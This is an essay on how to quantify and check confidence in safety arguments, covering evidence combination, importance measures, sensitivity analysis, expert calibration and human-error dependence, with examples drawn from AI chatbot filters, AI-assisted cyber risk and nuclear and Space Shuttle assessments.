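Suppose a model's results on one hacking benchmark leave a developer 90 percent confident that it can't carry out serious attacks. Suppose also that a model without this ability would certainly produce reassuring results on any other test. If a second benchmark is so similar to the first that the developer sees a 99 percent chance of reassuring results, getting them raises confidence only to 91 percent. If a different kind of test has only a 93 percent chance of giving reassuring results, getting them raises confidence to 97 percent.

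That is a reason to look beyond tests of the finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. It notes that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they pass tests at the end. Evidence about how a developer trained and designed a model could form a separate leg of the argument, although weak oversight at the company might affect both that leg and the testing.

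Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing provides 95 percent confidence in a software claim and automated analysis of the code provides 90 percent. If the two methods fail independently, their combined confidence is 99.5 percent. The argument also needs a side-claim that the methods are different enough, to which they assign 90 percent confidence. Multiplying the combined confidence by this figure gives 89.5 percent.

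The result is lower than the 95 percent from testing alone, which can't be right if the test evidence is unchanged. Multiplying by 0.9 assumes that if the two legs aren't independent, neither supports the claim. But even if the second leg only repeats the first, testing still supports the claim with 95 percent confidence. Allowing for both possibilities gives $0.9 \times 0.995 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.99$, so adding the second leg raises confidence rather than lowering it.

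### The dispute over quantified confidence

In a 2017 paper, Graydon and Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They altered many of the inventors' own examples to see whether the results stayed sensible. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these tests showed that all 12 methods could produce implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for decisions about critical systems.

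In one of their tests, an argument has 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. If a method averages the subclaims, the low one barely changes the result. With 19 subclaims at 0.95 and one at 0.05, for example, the average is still 0.905. In another test, one method's estimate of confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent when confidence that a list of hazards was complete was cut from 99.9 to 0.01 percent.

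Bloomfield and Rushby accept part of the criticism. They no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use, because both give very low figures for large arguments and largely ignore the reasons why the subclaims support the parent claim. Their new method chooses the formula according to those reasons. They illustrate it with three subclaims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| How the subclaims support the parent claim | Calculation | Confidence |
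|---|---|---|
| All must be true, with unknown dependence | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the ones before (0.90, then 0.89 and 0.95 given the earlier ones) | Product of conditional confidences | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| The strongest covers everything that the others cover | Highest figure | 0.90 |
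| Each addresses the same concerns independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a 150-fold difference. The three figures mean different things in some of the formulas, so the six results aren't exactly comparable. But an assessor has to decide which row describes the argument, and a developer can overstate confidence far more by favoring the lower rows than by rounding up each subclaim.

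The averaging row shows how easy it is to choose wrongly, because "the system is safe" could mean either of two things. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, one hazard accounts for 60 percent of the risk, a second for 30 percent, and other cases for 10 percent. Confidence that the system can handle each is 90, 95 and 80 percent respectively. The weighted average, 90.5 percent, is the probability that the system copes with whichever case arises. The probability that it can cope with all of them is at most 80 percent, the confidence in the weakest subclaim.

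Assurance 2.0 handles the example with 20 subclaims by separating logic from probability. Reviewers must first accept every subclaim as true and every step as sound, and only then calculate confidence. They would therefore reject the example for its bad subclaim before averaging anything. For the list of hazards, the method multiplies by the confidence that the list is complete, so the result falls close to zero when that confidence does.

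This deals with the extreme examples but helps less with moderate errors, because reviewers who are too optimistic about a subclaim are also likely to accept it as true. Graydon and Holloway had also asked for more than better behavior on constructed examples. According to Barrett and colleagues, the two found that inventors of such methods rarely tested them through controlled experiments or historical studies. Bloomfield and Rushby's report supports its new method with derivations and worked examples, not with a record of safety cases whose confidence scores matched how often their claims turned out to be true.

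Bloomfield and Rushby have advised using the figures mainly to compare arguments rather than as absolute probabilities. This is safer, but a shared bias can reverse the comparison if one argument has more claims than the other. Four independent claims at 0.97 give a combined confidence of 0.89, and ten at 0.99 give 0.90, so the longer argument is slightly stronger. If an assessor rates every claim 0.01 too low, the results are 0.85 and 0.82, and the shorter argument looks stronger.

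Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, try to preserve information that a single probability loses. They divide each judgment into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With $r$ pieces of evidence for a claim and $s$ against it, a common version of the formulas is

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

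If the favorable and unfavorable sides start with equal weight, eight favorable results and no unfavorable ones give an expected probability of 0.90, as do 89 favorable results and 9 unfavorable ones. But the uncertainty is 0.20 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, which helps a reviewer judge how much further testing might change the answer.

Herd and colleagues also use different rules for independent and dependent evidence. Combining two independent sets of eight favorable results raises the expected probability from 0.90 to 0.94. If the second set only repeats the first, the assessor should average them, which leaves the figure at 0.90. Their method also includes an estimate of how likely a conclusion is to be true when its premise is false, so the conclusion doesn't automatically fail when the premise does. That would help with the seven-day deadline. But experts have to estimate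 more numbers, and the method can't establish whether two pieces of evidence are independent.

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work with safety cases. Barrett and colleagues report that 13 of them had negative views of quantitative methods, only one had a positive view, and the other five had no opinion or an unclear one. Some interviewees doubted that a single number could reliably represent qualitative evidence. The one with a positive view had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities for them.

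### Words or numbers in the conclusion

Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to its failure. They contrast this with the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, even though engineers had serious concerns about the rocket's seals in cold weather.

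The question matters for AI because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins and colleagues note. The cyber template's main claim is that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This wording specifies neither a level of risk nor a level of confidence, so two reviewers could accept it while disagreeing about both.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend stating the probability of failure in the claim itself, and arguing for it there, when it matters to the decision. *Assurance 2.0* gives the example of 95 percent confidence that a system works more than 99.9 percent of the time. If a reader knows nothing else about the system, its probability of failing the next time it is used could be as high as 5.1 percent under Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright's formula.

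## Finding which estimates drive the total

An assessor who doubts a total rarely has time to recheck every estimate behind it, but reliability engineers have several ways to find the estimates that affect the total most. The chatbot fault tree is small enough to illustrate these methods. Its total, 0.00595, is the probability that the model complies with a dangerous request and the output filter either misjudges the answer or is offline.

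### Four importance measures

Let $Q$ be the total and $q_i$ the probability of basic event $i$. Let $Q(1_i)$ be the total if event $i$ were certain to happen, and $Q(0_i)$ the total if it were impossible. As Haugen and Rausand explain in *Importance of Basic Events*, the four measures are then:

- Birnbaum importance: $\partial Q/\partial q_i = Q(1_i) - Q(0_i)$
- Fussell-Vesely importance: the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing event $i$ has occurred, given that the top event has occurred
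- Risk achievement worth (RAW): $Q(1_i)/Q$
- Risk reduction worth (RRW): $Q/Q(0_i)$

| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 0.10 | 0.060 | 1.00 | 10 | unlimited |
| Filter misjudges | 0.05 | 0.099 | 0.84 | 17 | 6.0 |
| Filter is offline | 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.17 | 17 | 1.2 |

Birnbaum importance measures how fast the total changes as one estimate changes. Raising the filter's misjudgment rate by one percentage point adds 0.00099 to the total. Haugen and Rausand recommend using Birnbaum importance to plan data collection. An analyst can start with rough estimates, calculate each event's Birnbaum importance, and spend the most time on the events that score highest. One weakness is that an event's score does not depend on its own probability. The two ways the filter can fail have almost the same Birnbaum importance, although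 one is five times as likely as the other.

Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) does reflect that difference. About 84 percent of the risk involves a misjudgment and 17 percent involves an offline filter, with a small share involving both. Risk reduction worth contains nearly the same information, since it is approximately 1/(1 − FV). *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) uses this relation.

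*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defines the two "worth" measures for different decisions. Risk reduction worth helps engineers choose what to improve. A filter that never misjudged would cut the risk by a factor of 6, while one that never went offline would cut it by a factor of only 1.2. Risk achievement worth helps them choose what to maintain. The filter goes offline so rarely that its outages contribute little risk today, but if it stayed offline, the risk would be 17 times as high.

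The same two measures limit how far one bad estimate can throw off the total. If only the offline rate is wrong, the true total is at most 17 times the calculated total and at least the calculated total divided by 1.2. An assessor therefore only needs to worry about this estimate being too low.

Rankings can also be wrong because the estimates behind them are uncertain. *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model* (2008) proposes calculating the probability that one event is more important than another. Suppose the two filter estimates are medians of independent lognormal distributions. The misjudgment rate comes from tests, so it gets an error factor of 3, and the offline rate is a guess, so it gets an error factor of 10. There is then about a 15 percent chance that the filter is offline more often than it misjudges.

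### When a group matters more than its members

Multiplying an event's Birnbaum importance by $q_i/Q$ gives the percentage change in the total when the event's estimate changes by 1 percent. The results are 1.00 for the model's compliance, 0.83 for misjudgment and 0.16 for the offline rate. They add up to about 2, so if all three estimates are 1 percent too low, the total is about 2 percent too low.

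This shortcut works only for small biases. If the true probabilities are all double the estimates, the sum gives a total three times as high, but the correct total is four times as high.

The other measures have no general rule for groups. If the model always complied and the filter was always offline, the risk would be 168 times as high, the product of the two separate RAW figures. If the filter was always offline and always misjudged, the risk would be only 17 times as high, the same as for either problem alone. Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998), in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications*, found no simple relationship between importance measures for single components and those for groups.

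The NRC warns plant operators that risk rankings apply to individual contributors, not to sets of them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made the same point in a 2000 letter to the NRC's chairman, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, and called the cutoffs for "high" significance somewhat arbitrary. In one scheme, a component qualifies if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.1, if its RAW exceeds 100, or if both exceed lower cutoffs of 0.005 and 2, respectively.

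Suppose twenty components each have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.004 and a RAW below 100, and no two of them belong to the same cut set. None qualifies as highly significant, but together they account for 8 percent of the total risk. If all twenty failure rates came from one outdated manual and were five times too low, correcting them would raise the total by 32 percent.

An NRC meeting record describes a nuclear industry guide that called for a sensitivity study with failure rates raised by a factor of five. A review committee thought the factor was poorly justified and asked for a better justification. Raising a group of rates together can show the effect of a shared bias, but the result depends on how large a bias the analyst assumes.

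### Why changing one input at a time misses shared bias

In the usual sensitivity analysis, analysts change one input, record the new total, and restore the input before changing the next. They often present the results in a tornado plot, a bar chart with one bar for each input.

In the six-step chain with every step at 0.75, the total is 0.178. Raising any one step to its true value of 0.80 moves the total to 0.190. A tornado plot would show six short bars of equal length, which suggests that no single estimate matters much. Raising all six steps to 0.80 moves the total to 0.262.

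Some analysts also take the lowest and highest totals from such an exercise as the range of uncertainty. If each step could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.80, changing one step at a time gives totals from 0.166 to 0.190, but changing all of them together gives totals from 0.118 to 0.262, a range six times as wide.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and reported that 42 percent failed to explore the possible combinations of inputs properly. In their table, 34 percent of the papers changed one input at a time, 41 percent varied the inputs together, and 25 percent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. A 2017 preprint with the same title also gives the 42 percent figure, alongside 58 percent for analyses that varied the inputs together. Those two figures add up to 100,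 so they seem to leave out the unclear cases.

Changing one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, because each input's effect then doesn't depend on the values of the others. Saltelli and colleagues could confirm linearity for only 7 percent of the papers, while 61 percent used clearly nonlinear models. They chose highly cited papers because other researchers copy them, and suspect that ordinary practice is no better.

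If ten inputs each have a range, their possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one input at a time from the center never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere occupies only 0.25% of the cube's volume, so this method leaves most combinations untested. The cyber-misuse model of ransomware attacks on small companies also has ten factors, so the same figure applies to it.

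But a simple product is easier to analyze than the geometry suggests. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is linear, so changing one step at a time gives each step's effect correctly. Correcting any step of the chain multiplies the total by 1.067, whatever the values of the other five. The analyst's mistake is to stop there instead of multiplying the six corrections together, which would give the right answer of 1.47.

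Varying all the inputs at once doesn't solve the problem if the analyst draws each one independently. Suppose a Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each of the six steps evenly from 0.70 to 0.80. About 90 percent of the simulated totals will fall between 0.15 and 0.21. The simulation will almost never come close to the true total of 0.262, because all six draws would have to be near the top of their ranges. A shared bias toward low estimates would put all six true values there.

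Saltelli and colleagues suggest that some modelers may avoid the better methods because those methods reveal too much uncertainty. Letting every input vary can produce a range too wide to support a conclusion.

### Sobol indices

*Variance-based* sensitivity analysis starts with the uncertainty in the total and divides it among the inputs. The most common measures are named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For a total $y$ and an input $x_i$, the first-order index $S_i$ and the total index $S_{Ti}$ are

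$$S_i = \frac{V\big(E[y \mid x_i]\big)}{V(y)}, \qquad S_{Ti} = \frac{E\big[V(y \mid x_{\sim i})\big]}{V(y)}$$

where $V$ is a variance, $E$ is a mean and $x_{\sim i}$ stands for all the inputs except $x_i$. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of $x_i$. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew everything except $x_i$. With independent inputs, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, because it includes the effects that $x_i$ has in combination with other inputs.

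Suppose the chatbot's developer is most uncertain about how often the model complies:

| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Filter misjudges | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Filter is offline | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The compliance rate accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the total. Its Birnbaum importance is about 40 percent lower than that of the other two inputs, but its standard deviation is five times as large. When the uncertainties in a fault tree's inputs are independent, an input's share of the variance, called its first-order index, is the squared product of its Birnbaum importance and its standard deviation, divided by the variance of the total.

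By Fussell-Vesely importance, the filter's misjudgments contribute five times as much risk as its outages, so reducing misjudgments would improve safety more. But the table shows that the two rates contribute almost equally to the uncertainty, so a better estimate of either would be about equally useful.

An input's Sobol index depends on how much uncertainty the assessor assigns to that input. An input entered as a single number has an index of zero, even if the number is badly wrong. If the assessor gives a range that is too narrow, the index is usually too low, so overconfident estimates seem to need the least checking.

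### What correlated inputs do to the indices

Analysts usually assume that the inputs are independent when they interpret these indices. Saltelli, Ratto and Tarantola (2001) noted in *Model-Free Importance Indicators for Dependent Input* that analysts can still calculate such indices when inputs are correlated, but that the indices become less useful for sensitivity analysis.

When two inputs are perfectly correlated, learning one also reveals the other, so the first-order indices count the same variance twice and can add up to more than 1. The total index of each is zero, because an analyst who knows one already knows the other.

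Partly correlated errors can be just as misleading. Suppose the errors in the six-step chain are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. For the logarithm of the total, each step then has a first-order index of 0.58, and the six add up to 3.5. Each step's total index is only 0.03. Analysts often treat inputs with low total indices as safe to fix at one value, and by that rule they would fix all six steps here.

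Entering the common source of error as a separate input solves this problem. If a single source causes the correlation in this example, it accounts for 86 percent of the variance. The six separate errors account for the other 14 percent, or a little over 2 percent each. An assessor who sees these figures knows to investigate the source before any individual step.

Saltelli and colleagues think a sensitivity method should ideally be able to treat a group of inputs as one. The 2008 paper on ranking under uncertainty similarly concludes that when identical components share one uncertain failure rate, the analyst should test the rate instead of each component.

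### Dividing up the rise in cyber risk

Murray and colleagues used another method, *Shapley attribution*, to divide up the extra damage they expected from AI-assisted cyberattacks. In game theory, a player's Shapley value is their share of what a team achieves, calculated as the average amount the team's result rises when that player joins, over every order in which the players could join. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981), in *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, showed that several measures of a component's importance are closely related to such values.

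In the cyber models, the "players" are the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. Each one "arrives" when its mean changes from the baseline without AI, $B_i$, to the value with AI, $U_i$. A doubling of the success rate adds more damage if the number of attackers has already risen, so on an ordinary scale the amount depends on the order. Murray and colleagues avoided this by using the logarithm of the total. Because the total is a product, the Shapley value is then the same in every order:

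$$\phi_i = \ln\frac{U_i}{B_i}$$

They divided the logarithm of each multiplier by the sum of the absolute values of all the logarithms to get a percentage. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, the success rate by 2 and the damage by 1.2, and leaves the number of attempts unchanged. The total is then 3.6 times as high. The success rate accounts for 54 percent of the increase, the number of attackers for 32 percent, the damage for 14 percent and the number of attempts for none.

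A factor that accounted for most of the change in one of the nine scenarios could be unimportant in another, or reduce the risk. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimates for this factor came from a language model, and the reason given in its output was that more attempts would increase the risk of police detection and require infrastructure that attackers lack.

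Murray and colleagues also divided the change in the probability of success among the steps of an attack. The five most influential steps were getting into the network, running malicious code, gaining higher permissions, moving between machines and causing the final damage. The pattern was inconsistent across scenarios. Getting into the network was among the most important steps in many of them, but its share of the change was negative in some others.

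Some of the negative values are probably artifacts. In several scenarios, the language model's narrow ranges helped push the mean of at least one main factor below its baseline, and the attribution counts that difference as an effect of AI.

To save time, the researchers also did not ask for new estimates of factors whose baseline probability was at least 85 percent. If those factors keep their baseline values, the total leaves out any increase in them. One such omission has a small effect, because a probability of 0.85 can rise by at most 18 percent, but increases in three such factors could together raise the total by up to 63 percent.

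### Why attribution doesn't detect bias

A Shapley value describes how two sets of estimates differ, whether or not either set is accurate. If the estimates of the number of attackers with and without AI are both ten times too low, their ratio and the attribution are still correct, but the total is ten times too low.

If only the estimate with AI is wrong, the attribution changes. Readers can't tell from the result whether a factor has a large share because AI really helps attackers with it or because the estimator exaggerated.

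A shared bias can even leave every percentage unchanged. In the example above, suppose the estimator is too cautious and the true multipliers are the squares of the estimates: 2.25 for the number of attackers, 4 for the success rate and 1.44 for the damage. Every logarithm doubles, so the shares are still 32, 54 and 14 percent, but the risk has risen 13-fold instead of 3.6-fold. The human experts and the language model could therefore agree on which factors matter most and still disagree about the total by as much as they did.

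Murray and colleagues also measured how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total, which is closer to what Sobol indices measure. They used Borgonovo's delta indices, which compare the total's whole distribution, not only its variance, before and after fixing one factor. All four factors contributed similar amounts.

The simulation takes all the inputs in a run from one expert, so the inputs are correlated, which may make the factors look more alike in these indices than they are. The indices also rely on the language model's ranges, which may be too narrow.

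### Better evidence or a different source

Sensitivity analysis can identify the inputs for which new data would reduce the uncertainty most, a use that *The future of sensitivity analysis* calls "data worth assessment". To find the inputs most likely to be biased, which sensitivity analysis can't do, an assessor has to check where each estimate came from, which other estimates share its source, and whether that source tends to err in one direction.

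In the chatbot example, the compliance rate accounts for most of the variance, so it is the obvious candidate for more data. The offline rate has the weakest evidence, because it is a guess. A bias shared by two estimates can also have a large effect on the total. Suppose the same testers supplied both the compliance rate and the filter's misjudgment rate, and real attackers are more persistent than these testers. If both true rates are 1.5 times the estimates, the total is 0.0126, more than twice the calculated 0.00595. If only the offline rate were wrong, it would have to be eight times its estimate to have the same effect.

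Reducing random error and finding bias require different evidence. If the developer asks the same testers to try four times as many requests, the random error in both rates will fall by half, but the bias will remain. The Sobol index of the compliance rate will also fall, so checking that rate will seem less important even though the total is still less than half of what it should be. A smaller test by more persistent attackers would give a noisier estimate but could reveal the bias.

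## Correcting estimates against experience

The chatbot's developer could measure the testers' bias because attackers can try the same model again. But many component estimates are expert judgments about events that nobody can rerun. For those, an analyst can only check how well the same experts judge other questions, or wait and compare the total with what happens.

### Test questions for experts

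The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the *classical model*, the best-known method for checking experts. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains that experts answer both the questions of interest and calibration questions from their own field, usually about ten of them. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst knows them or will learn them later. For each question, an expert usually gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.

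The analyst then calculates two scores. *Information* measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a broad background distribution. *Statistical accuracy* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The three percentiles create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. If $p_i$ are these shares and $s_i$ are the shares observed over $N$ questions, the analyst calculates

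$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, three experts might score as follows:

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Ranges too narrow | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Medians too low | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.003 |

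The third expert's ranges contain nine of the ten true values, as 90 percent ranges should. The score is still very poor because every median is too low.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

A test of ten questions can reveal only a large bias. Suppose an expert's medians are too low by a quarter of the typical random error, so that 60 percent of true values exceed them instead of 50. Six out of ten is an ordinary result for an unbiased expert. Detecting the bias with 80 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level would take about 200 questions. In a chain of more than 16 such estimates, the combined bias would be larger than the typical combined random error.

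### The record of performance weights

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they scored the combined distributions on the same questions they had used to set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one study. For a fairer test, they set the weights using 80 percent of the questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

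Performance weights outperformed equal weights by giving narrower ranges. In the larger set of studies, their average statistical accuracy on new questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Colson and Cooke found that performance weights roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. Narrower ranges are useful for a decision, but they are not evidence that the weights remove bias.

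The median of the combined distribution also tends to be closer to the truth than a simple average of the experts' medians. The simple average had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted median and 1.46 times that of the median from equally weighted distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions, and weighting experts by performance reduced the error by only about another 12 percent.

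Critics have questioned the gain from weighting. Clemen tested 14 studies by removing one question at a time, recalculating the weights and predicting the missing answer. Performance weights predicted better than equal weights in nine, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used a similar method and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

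Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose two experts put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, and a coin lands heads exactly half the time. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight based on the remaining tosses, and the combined probability of the missing tail falls to 0.32. If the analyst removes a head instead, the second expert gets the larger weight, and the combined probability of the missing head falls to 0.32.

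The example is convincing, but Cooke invented the model and co-wrote both reviews. In one of the 33 studies, equal weights did better than the model's weights, however many questions the researchers used to set them. Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the method also takes a lot of work.

Cooke and colleagues found stronger evidence that experts really differ. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded that of 95 percent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. About three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the accuracy test at the 5 percent level.

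### Recalibrating the answers

Weighting experts changes only how much each one's answer counts, so it can't remove a bias that all of them share. If every expert's median is too low, every weighted average of those medians is too low as well. To correct a shared bias, an analyst has to change the answers themselves.

Clemen and Lichtendahl (2002), in *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence*, estimate three multipliers from an expert's past answers. If an expert gives a lower percentile $L$, a median $R$ and an upper percentile $U$, the corrected values are

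$$R^* = \beta R, \qquad L^* = R^* - \alpha_L (R - L), \qquad U^* = R^* + \alpha_U (U - R)$$

They tried this on seven experts who had estimated how many objects entered orbit in each of 26 years. For one expert, 18 of the 26 true values fell outside the estimated ranges, when only two or three should have. The most plausible corrections cut this expert's medians by more than half ($\beta = 0.41$), doubled the distance from the median to the lower percentile and made the distance to the upper percentile nearly eight times as large. The expert's next estimate had a median of 712, with lower and upper percentiles of 572 and 865. After correction, the median was 335 and the percentiles were 2 and 1,490.

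A second version of the model treats the experts as members of one population, so it can correct an expert who has no track record. It changed a new expert's percentiles from 400, 450 and 500 to 38, 417 and 1,202. This correction assumes that the new expert resembles the seven and that the new question resembles the old ones. A single multiplier can't describe an expert who overestimates small quantities and underestimates large ones, as people did with causes of death. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) lets the bias vary with the true value.

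For single probabilities, *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) describes a widely used correction to the odds:

$$\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = \delta \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The factor $\delta$ shifts every estimate in the same direction, and $\gamma$ moves estimates toward 0.50 or away from it. If an assessor's odds have consistently been a quarter too low, setting $\delta$ to 4/3 and $\gamma$ to 1 turns 0.75 into 0.80. In the six-step chain, that raises the total from 0.178 to the correct 0.262. But an error in $\delta$ is itself a bias shared by every step. If a short record leads the analyst to set $\delta$ at 1.6, each step becomes 0.83 and the total becomes 0.32, which is 23 percent too high.

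Experts may also change their estimates if they suspect the analyst of adjusting them. The statistician Leonard Savage warned that the two could then end up "on the escalator to perdition", each trying to compensate for the other. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit they have no strong counterargument, but think most experts would rather be well calibrated.

### Widening the ranges

The simplest correction widens the range without changing the median. *Overprecision*, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, is "pervasive and hard to correct", according to *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite five studies in which training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

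Better questions help experts give more accurate ranges. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a low value, a high value and a best guess, then stated their confidence in the range. SaferAI asks its experts for the same four things. In the study, ranges meant to hold the true value 80 percent of the time held it 68 percent of the time, which the researchers considered much better than earlier results. If errors are normally distributed, the ranges needed to be about 29 percent wider to reach 80 percent.

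Widening a range also raises the mean of a quantity with a long upper tail. For a lognormal quantity whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, a 29 percent wider range raises the mean by 39 percent. If an analyst multiplies three such quantities, the mean of their product rises by a factor of 2.7. An analyst who widens every range "to be safe" therefore raises the expected loss, and should do so only if the ranges were too narrow.

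### Generic rates and local data

Failure rates are easier to correct than opinions because failures keep happening. An engineer usually starts with a generic rate from many sites and updates it with the local record. In the simplest Bayesian version, the engineer treats the generic rate as if it came from $k_0$ failures in $T_0$ years. After $k$ local failures in $T$ years, the new estimate is

$$\frac{k_0 + k}{T_0 + T}$$

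Suppose other companies' experience suggests that an AI monitoring service goes down once every five years, and the analyst gives this the weight of two outages in ten years. If the local service has gone down three times in five years, the estimate rises from 0.20 to $5/15 = 0.33$ outages a year. The local record alone would give 0.60. If the analyst had instead given the other companies' experience the weight of 20 outages in 100 years, the same local record would raise the estimate only to 0.22.

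A shared bias is easier to find when the analyst pools records. In one hypothetical assessment, the failure rates of twenty components all come from the same manual. Those rates imply 0.1 failures per component over the period on record, or two in total, but ten occur. Most components have one failure or none, so no single record looks alarming. If the rates were right, the chance of ten or more failures in total would be about 1 in 20,000. Updating the components one by one would correct each rate only slightly and miss the common problem.

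Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) report in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* that nuclear analysts routinely update rates this way. The corrections can also lower the estimated risk. In early nuclear assessments, experts' estimates of how often accidents would begin were higher than the rates later calculated from data.

### Chains of human error

People who fail at one task are often more likely to fail at the next, because they share the same misunderstanding, procedure or shortage of time. The 1983 handbook for THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, has five levels of dependence between one task and the next. If a person would normally fail the second task with probability $N$, the formulas give the probability of failing it after the first task has failed. Suppose an operator fails to open a valve with probability 0.01, and a supervisor normally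 fails to notice such a mistake with probability 0.01:

| Dependence | Formula | Supervisor fails, given operator's failure | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $N$ | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 0.505 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely as it would be under independence. It also makes the supervisor's error rate matter much less. Entering 0.005 for $N$ instead of 0.01 lowers the low-dependence result by only 8 percent, while choosing low dependence when moderate is right makes the result 61 percent too low. An analyst with limited time should therefore use it to choose the right dependence level.

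NRC guidance on human reliability recommends modeling tasks separately when one depends on another. It also advises against counting on "heroic" actions or actions that operators have no procedure or training for. In IDHEAS-DEP, a later NRC method, analysts identify what relationship between two failures could make them dependent before estimating how strong it is.

Long chains can still produce implausibly low probabilities. Four tasks with a failure probability of 0.01 each, and low dependence from each to the next, would all fail only twice in a million attempts. Analysts therefore often set a floor for the joint probability. Published floors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, depending on the method and the circumstances. A common choice is 1 in 100,000, which one guideline justifies partly by the rate of sudden cardiac death, since an operator might collapse before doing anything.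 Little data supports any of these figures.

A floor protects the total against unforeseen causes of dependence, but it doesn't identify what could be improved. Industry analysts have found that using floors indiscriminately can also distort the ranking of accident sequences. EPRI (2026) proposes dividing each human failure into an independent part, a part with known common causes and a part with unknown ones. The last part is the floor, shown as a separate event so that readers can see how much of the total comes from it.

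The same problem arises if a company relies on several employees to approve an AI agent's risky actions. Three reviewers who each miss 1 percent of dangerous actions will together miss far more than one in a million if they all read the same misleading summary.

### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

All these methods correct the parts of an assessment. They can't show whether the total leaves something out, so engineers have also compared totals with experience.

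In 2011, NASA analysts applied their latest Space Shuttle risk model to earlier flights, using the Shuttle's design at the time of each flight. The model included what the agency had learned from losing Challenger and Columbia. It put the risk of losing the crew on the first flight at 1 in 12. Early forecasts had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000.

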